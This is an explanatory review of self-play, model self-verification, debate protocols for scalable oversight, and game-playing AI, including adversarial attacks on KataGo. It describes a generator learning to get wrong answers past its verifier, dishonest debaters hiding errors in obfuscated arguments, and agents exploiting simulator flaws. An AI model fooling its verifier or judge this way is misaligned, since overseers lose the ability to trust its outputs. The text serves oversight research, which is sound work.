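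Self-play relies on the transitive part, where an agent that beats its predecessor also beats everything before that. Where this holds, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because an agent learns almost nothing from further games once it almost always wins, whereas its latest copy is always about as good as it is. When the cyclic part is large, self-play can improve an agent against one opponent while making it worse against another.

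Balduzzi and colleagues suggest keeping a population of agents, calculating the equilibrium mixture among them and training each new agent against that mixture. They tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and on a smoother variant. Both games are strongly cyclic, and the population methods did far better than plain self-play. But the equilibrium only accounts for strategies already in the population. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if no agent plays scissors, the equilibrium is to always play paper.

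### More players, or shared interests

An equilibrium strategy guarantees much less when there are more than two players. For example, suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three flip fair coins, everyone breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side, chosen by a shared coin flip, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average, whatever she does.

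When players share interests, self-play can fail in a different way, by settling on a convention that other partners don't follow. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and they will if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. Self-play might settle on either, and a driver trained to keep left will always pass its own copies safely but crash into people who keep right. Cooperating with people is often more like this than like Go, so a system that has learned an equilibrium through self-play can still cooperate badly with them.

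Reaching an equilibrium isn't certain in these games either. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists both convergence and non-convergence results for fictitious play outside zero-sum games. Fictitious play does converge in potential games, for example, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change strategy, but it is exponentially slow in the worst case.

The zero-sum theorem also doesn't cover proposer–solver training. If the solver earns the fraction $s$ of attempts it gets right and the proposer earns $1-s$, their rewards always add up to 1, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But the usual rule against impossible tasks gives both sides zero when the solver never succeeds. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the two sides share an interest in avoiding such tasks.

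### How much a model can gain by checking itself

The rules of rock-paper-scissors determine who won, but for most of what people want from language models, a grader has to decide which answers are good. The cheapest grader is the model itself. Many researchers expect self-grading to help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn that intuition into a quantity. A generator $f$ writes answers and a verifier $g$ scores them; the two may be the same model. $J(f)$ is the average true quality of the generator's answers, such as the fraction that are right. A weighting rule $w$ uses the verifier's scores, $\hat u_g$, to make highly scored answers more common, which gives a new distribution of answers, $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in true quality:

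$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

In the simplest version, the rule keeps the answers that the verifier accepts and drops the rest. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are right and 60 wrong. The verifier accepts 36 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so 36 of the 48 accepted answers, or 75%, are right. The gap is 35 percentage points. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of answers are right and the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at rates $a$ and $b$, the accepted answers are right with probability

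$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b},$$

which is higher than $p$ exactly when $a$ is higher than $b$ (as long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong).

Now suppose that training rewards acceptance, and the generator learns to get 80% of its wrong answers accepted. The verifier still accepts 36 right answers, but it now accepts 48 wrong ones. Only about 43% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap has shrunk to 3 points. The share of all answers accepted, which is what training rewards, has risen from 48% to 84%, even though the generator is right exactly as often as before. So a gap measured before training describes how the verifier does on the mistakes the generator makes at that point. It may not hold for the mistakes that training against this verifier will encourage.

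Song and colleagues also show that if a model trains on the reweighted answers and copies them to within an error $\varepsilon$, its true quality rises by at least $\mathrm{gap} - \varepsilon$. A single round of self-improvement is therefore sound, provided the gap is positive. The gains would compound over further rounds if the verifier and its error rates stayed the same. A generator that had reached 75% would then go to about 93% in the second round and 98% in the third.

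In experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap instead fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. One likely reason is that a verifier repeats its mistakes. If it always accepts the same 12 wrong answers, filtering the 48 accepted answers again removes nothing, and the share of right answers stays at 75%. Song and colleagues also found that when they drew many answers to each question, later rounds were less likely to include a right one. Rare right answers had presumably disappeared because the model couldn't recognise them.

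### Where the gap is small

Language models can struggle to check answers that a computer program could check easily. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, whose solutions can be checked by looking for repeated numbers. Only the largest models benefited usefully from filtering their answers with their own checks. In one family, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the smaller models gained nothing. Very small models also failed to improve on school mathematics with nearly every method of checking.

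The most relevant result for oversight comes from Song and colleagues' tests pairing different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with a more capable verifier and shrank with a more capable generator, whose errors were harder to spot. The least favourable pairing they tested was a weaker model checking a stronger one, which is roughly the situation scalable oversight is supposed to handle. In that pairing, the gap wasn't always positive.

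Song and colleagues found that the gap almost vanished on factual recall. On 3,610 trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every model in the family they report, including one that answered 41% correctly. They suggest that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and that asking it to check its answer adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with more exposure. Further training on unrelated facts could reopen it, because the models lost the ability to recall a fact faster than the ability to recognise it. Much larger models showed the same pattern. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of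 the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

If GPT 5.4 judged its own guesses that well, filtering would lift its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. But the researchers supplied those incorrect scores, and a model's own wrong guesses are harder for it to reject because it finds them plausible. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether filtering helps. They found that more reasoning effort didn't close the gap. They also found that when a fact changed and models were trained on the new answer, they gave it when asked but still accepted the old one as correct, so a model used as a verifier would approve out-of-date answers.

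Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual gaps from *computational* gaps, which exist because some solutions are easier to check than to find, and *aesthetic* gaps, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. Aesthetic gaps have no ground truth, so nobody can calculate $J$ for them. This is a problem because aesthetic tasks are where people would most like to replace human raters.

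### Debate before a limited judge

A verifier working alone misses any flaw it can't recognise. In debate, a second model has an incentive to find such flaws and point them out. Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem about how much this could help.

Their theorem uses the language of computational complexity. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the standard mathematical stand-in for "feasible". A judge with only that much time can directly answer the questions in a class called P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge merely checks it, they can handle the class NP, which includes sudoku on grids of any size. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains everything in NP and,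 almost all experts believe, a great deal more, such as who wins a Go-like game of limited length under perfect play. Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play by both debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. The proof is short:

1. By a known theorem, anyone can rewrite a PSPACE question as a claim of the form "there is a statement $x_0$ such that for every reply $x_1$ there is a statement $x_2$ such that … the test $H$ accepts". The number of turns is polynomial, and so is the time that $H$ takes.
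2. Alice argues for "yes" and makes the "there is" choices. Bob argues for "no" and makes the "for every" choices.
3. If the claim is true, Alice has an opening that keeps it true whatever Bob replies, and the same goes for each of her later turns. If the claim is false, Bob can always reply in a way that keeps it false.
4. When the turns run out, the judge runs $H$ on the statements that the two of them made.

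In a debate with perfect play, the side with the right answer always wins. The judge needs to see only one debate, even though exponentially many may be possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Say Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two numbers have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge never counts anything, but Bob has to know the true count at every stage.

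The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for every question that debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For example, suppose the debate is about a calculation made up of simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps.

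Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, and the assumptions behind them are far from practice. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge's test $H$ is never wrong, because it defines the right answer, but a human judge makes mistakes that debaters could learn to exploit. Irving and colleagues rest their hopes on the claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle.

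Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, so the results about equilibrium apply to it, but so does the problem of cycling. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because nobody makes them any more, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, trials with human debaters and judges revealed a more specific problem. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for these *obfuscated arguments* and thought the problem might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification.

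Their example also uses primes and starts with a thousand-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method for ordinary computers would find them in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which. If he guesses a range each time and Alice divides it into ten again, the chance that his range still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can make her claims without knowing.

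The judge can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a good argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can factor the number.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater does only a little more work than solving the problem would take, and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols treat human judgement as a black box that anyone can consult without seeing how it works. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument step by step, the other, Bob, points to a step, and the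 judge checks it. The debaters predict what people would say about each step, so only the judge's checks use human time. The debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, $T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for noisy judgements. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, estimating that 75% of people would say it had a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who say it has such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

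This version requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If every judgement probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. With $K=1$, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than anyone would need in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer ratings would be enough.

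The biggest restriction is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. This prevents obfuscation because Bob can inspect every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI could follow is short. Some knowledge may have no human-checkable version of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some steps.

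### Prover-estimator debate

To shorten the argument, debaters must again split claims into smaller ones, which brings back obfuscation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring Bob only to give sensible probabilities instead of finding the error.

In each round, Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if his later estimates show that she was right about the direction. When the splitting ends, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so that an honest Alice who eventually shows that Bob was wrong can make up for her earlier losses.

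In the earlier argument with ten subclaims, one is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, while remaining certain that one of them is false. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she can't locate the error either and so can't gain from it.

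The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels of splitting. If Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims, and splits the problem in a way that is stable in a sense measured by a number $\rho$, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. For any Alice, honest or not, some Bob can limit her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Answering a tenth of the questions wrongly would therefore reduce her reward by about a tenth.

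Stability requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing the majority would take a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with ten essential steps, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so $\rho$ is 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the debate. With five levels, the drug example needs roughly 1,000 debates and the proof 100,000.

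The protocol rejects honest arguments that aren't stable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims, where everything may depend on one step, and debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It isn't clear how many important questions can be divided this way.

Bob may also need much more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. That part is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way. The recommended approach is to update Bob several times for every update to Alice. The guarantee is about averages, so the judge can still be wrong about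 a particular question. The original preprint had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected version.

### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two debaters will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. They ask whether a judge could question a single model instead. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question. The method relies on the mathematical structure of the calculation, so it fails when the calculation queries a black box, such as human judgement. This limitation is the main theoretical reason for adding a second debater.

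Chen and colleagues show that one model is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would not change if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it did. The judge can then rely on spot checks. If the model would have to lie about at least 10% of the judgements to support a false conclusion, 44 random checks would catch a lie 99% of the time. The rest of the protocol stops the model from changing its claims once it knows which judgements the judge will check.

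The motivating example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad clause among a thousand can ruin it, so the verdict on the contract isn't robust, and 44 random checks would miss the clause about 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question. That helps when raters make occasional slips, but somebody still has to look at the bad clause, and an opponent with an incentive to find it would help more than a random check.

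## Evidence from games

Games are the clearest example of self-play taking training past what people can check, since a program can keep learning from play that no human fully understands. They are also a good place to study how this kind of training fails, because a loss is indisputable.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored a position with a weighted sum of features he had chosen, such as how many pieces each side had left. It adjusted the weights by comparing this score with the one it got after looking a few moves ahead. Tesauro's TD-Gammon instead used a neural network to estimate each side's chance of winning at backgammon. If the estimate rose from 50% to 60% after a move, training raised the earlier estimate, and at the end of the game it used the actual result in place of a new estimate. TD-Gammon reached roughly the level of the best human players. According to *Mastering the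 Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), self-play also produced strong programs for chess, Othello and Scrabble. But people still designed the input features for these early programs, and some of the programs started from hand-picked piece values or trained against existing software.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from the moves of human experts before improving through self-play, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its network started with random settings and improved through a loop:

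1. The network receives a position. It gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Each of its 1,600 simulations follows promising moves to a position the search hasn't examined yet, gets the network's estimate for that position and updates the average value of the moves that led there.
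3. The program picks a move according to how often the search tried it. It does this for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimate gets closer to the actual result.
5. The updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating the games.

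The search decides where to look by picking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$P(a)$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N(a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, and $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. With $c=1$, A scores about 0.17 and B about 0.59, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays high and B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, training pushes the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. In similar positions, the network will then give B a high probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead.

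Training minimises

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises the difference between the estimate $v$ and the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second penalises the difference between the move probabilities $p$ and the search's probabilities $\pi$. The third penalises large values of the network's parameters $\theta$.

This works because the search plays much better than the network does alone. At the end of the longest run, the network's Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games, so the network still had a far stronger player to imitate. By contrast, when Song and colleagues had language models filter their own answers, the gain from filtering nearly vanished within two or three rounds. The rules of Go probably explain much of the difference. They determine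 what each move leads to during the search, and every game ends with a result that doesn't depend on the network's own evaluation.

Silver and colleagues first ran the loop for three days, during which the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed features.

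To compare self-play with human data more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. This supports the claim that human examples can limit a system, at least when it only imitates them. It doesn't show that starting from human games and then using self-play does lasting harm, because AlphaGo Master, which was trained that way, also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other features and in its training.

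AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and came to prefer some new variants. But it learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about *ladders*, a way of capturing stones through a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. So a program's strength at one part of the game doesn't reliably show that it has learned another part that people find easy.

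### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied almost the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It dropped the 400-game test, so the newest network always generated the games, and it allowed for draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave the full evaluation, including a much longer run for Go.

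| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Training games (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Result over 100 games (2017) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Result (2018) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2% wins | 61% wins |

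Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on decades of human work. In the 2018 matches, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that only generated games. For chess, they generated about 1,360 games per second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Self-play is practical on this scale only because simulating a whole game of chess takes very little computation.

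DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The same method worked for chess and Go, but nobody showed that a network's skill at one game carried over to the other. AlphaZero is strong evidence that a system can keep improving over millions of games against itself, but not that its skill would carry over to tasks without clear scoring.

### AlphaStar and the league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the other is doing. Players have roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Strategies also tend to beat each other in cycles, which plain self-play handles badly. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues dealt with these cycles by training their program, AlphaStar, in a *league* of current players and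 frozen copies of earlier ones.

The league had three kinds of learner:

- *Main agents* were the players that DeepMind wanted to end up with. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on opponents from the whole league, chosen mostly for being hard to beat. The remaining 15% went to opponents they had forgotten how to beat and to past exploiters.
- *Main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
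- *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Exploiters only needed a trick that beat the main agents, because the main agents would then meet it in training and have to learn to counter it. They didn't need to be good all-round players. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, so that they would look for new tricks.

The league favoured hard opponents by giving each a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ was the learner's chance of beating that opponent and a larger $p$ favoured hard opponents more strongly. With $p=1$ and three opponents that a learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would meet them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of games. Ordinary fictitious play would give each opponent a third of the games. That wastes games on opponents the learner nearly always beats, and the learner can do well on average while still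 losing badly to one unusual strategy.

After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar's ratings on the official game server placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as the first time an AI reached the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. The league didn't seem to be cycling. The equilibrium mixture of its players put most of its weight on recent ones, and the main agents kept improving against test opponents that had not taken part in training. In smaller experiments, agents trained by plain self-play earned a high rating but were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves.

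AlphaStar, however, depended heavily on human games. Every agent began by imitating players in 971,000 recorded games, which alone enabled it to beat 84% of ranked players. During self-play, Vinyals and colleagues penalised agents for straying too far from the human-like policy and sometimes rewarded them for following strategies sampled from human games. They found this use of human data critical, because a random change of strategy almost never works in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft before learning to use them, so training discourages it from building them.

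AlphaStar played its test games under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it and return with a plan. "Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" acknowledges that these games don't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes hide-and-seek experiments in which teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated room with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Hiders earned 1 when they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The reward had no term for using boxes or ramps.

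The teams went through six stages. First, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders started building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million rounds later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages, but after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, grab the box beneath them and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

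This "box surfing" was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do so even when they weren't touching the ground. Agents also exploited other flaws in the simulator. According to Packt Hub, a technology site, hiders abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Some hiders picked up a box and ran away forever, so Baker and colleagues added a 10-point penalty for leaving the play area.

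In all these cases the agents were playing hide-and-seek well according to the reward. The flaws were in the simulated world, which allowed things its designers had not intended. Competition gave the agents a strong reason to find such flaws, and some took hundreds of millions of rounds to appear. A designer who stopped watching after 110 million rounds would have thought the agents' strategies had stopped changing.

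The experiment also tested whether skills carry over to new tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five tasks with the same controls and kinds of objects. Hide-and-seek training gave a slight advantage over two other starting points on three tasks, but not on the other two. In one of those two, the agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder. They had already learned to build shelters in the game, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, concluded that the agents had the skill but couldn't use it in another context without a lot more training. If skills transfer this poorly between two tasks in the same simulated room, success in a game is weak evidence about work outside it. But the agents were far smaller than modern language models, so their poor transfer may not be typical.

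### How a weak player beat KataGo

Ordinary matches can fail to reveal weaknesses that a determined opponent would find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trained by much the same method as AlphaZero. People, including many professionals, had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaws they found.

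"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but couldn't see the network's weights. Its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training used only the attacker's moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

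Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them, but KataGo trained under rules made for computers, which leave every stone on the board. The attacker scattered a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the territory didn't count. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. A human might reasonably call these wins a technicality. When the researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

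They then trained another attacker against the fixed program, which found a real weakness in KataGo's play. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, gradually surrounds the ring, and captures all of it at once. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits*, or simulations, per move. That much search normally makes KataGo far stronger than any human. With 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, so longer training doesn't explain its wins. It was also a poor Go player in general and lost to human amateurs.

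KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become less cyclic as players get stronger, which would make such a loop unlikely among top programs. The result gives a very high lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which both normally play at a superhuman level. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which should be enough for a professional to beat anyone. Wang and colleagues report that in separate work by Timbers and co-authors, an attacker won 65% of games against a replica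 of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

The attacker could practise against KataGo without limit, while KataGo couldn't learn between games. This was arguably unfair, since a human champion who forgot every game might have exploitable habits too. But companies often release AI systems that stay the same for months, which gives attackers a similar opportunity. People also find this particular attack easy to defend against once someone explains it to them, whereas training KataGo to defend against it turned out to be much harder.

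### Three defences

KataGo's developers first tried seeding self-play with positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They began 0.08% of games this way from December 2022, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

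Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In each of the nine rounds of *iterated adversarial training*, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The aim was to train the defender against successive attacks until none were left.

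Their other defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program around a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program learned entirely from its own games, so it couldn't pick up the weakness by imitating a convolutional program. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with enough search.

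New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
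| Nine rounds of training | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where KataGo then needed to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions made that capture illegal, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survived. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marked every move the rule forbade. Tseng and colleagues trained the gift attacker with 6% of the computation used to train the defender.

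In the nine-round defence, each defender usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds when given at least a modest amount of search. But the ninth-round attacker, which had used 26% as much total computation as the defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker had used less than 5% as much and won 81% at 512 visits, which is well above the level Tseng and colleagues count as superhuman. Its win rate levelled off at 4% against a defender making 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made attacks require more computation and, at high levels of search, made them less reliable.

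The attackers in this experiment all found variations on the ring, changing its size, its position or the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against every version in about the same way, but the defenders had to learn about the versions almost one at a time. Finding each new attack took far longer than learning to defend against it, and across the nine rounds, attackers used 18 times as much computation as defenders. More efficient ways of finding attacks might therefore make the approach work better.

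### Whether self-play is to blame

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that evaluates positions the same way. If it wrongly rates ring-shaped groups as safe, its opponent does too and rarely attacks them, so the captures that would correct the mistake rarely happen. AlphaGo Zero's training adds random noise so that the search sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly, but a single such move won't start a ring attack, which takes many moves to set up.

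Self-play is a plausible explanation for KataGo's weakness, but the experiments don't establish it. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally, and neither study included a strong Go program trained another way. The failed defences also suggest that self-play isn't the whole explanation. Seeded positions and adversarial games gave KataGo many examples of rings, yet it still didn't learn the general idea that amateurs pick up quickly. Self-play may explain why KataGo rarely saw such positions in its original training, but its failure to learn enough from them later may be due to how the network generalises.

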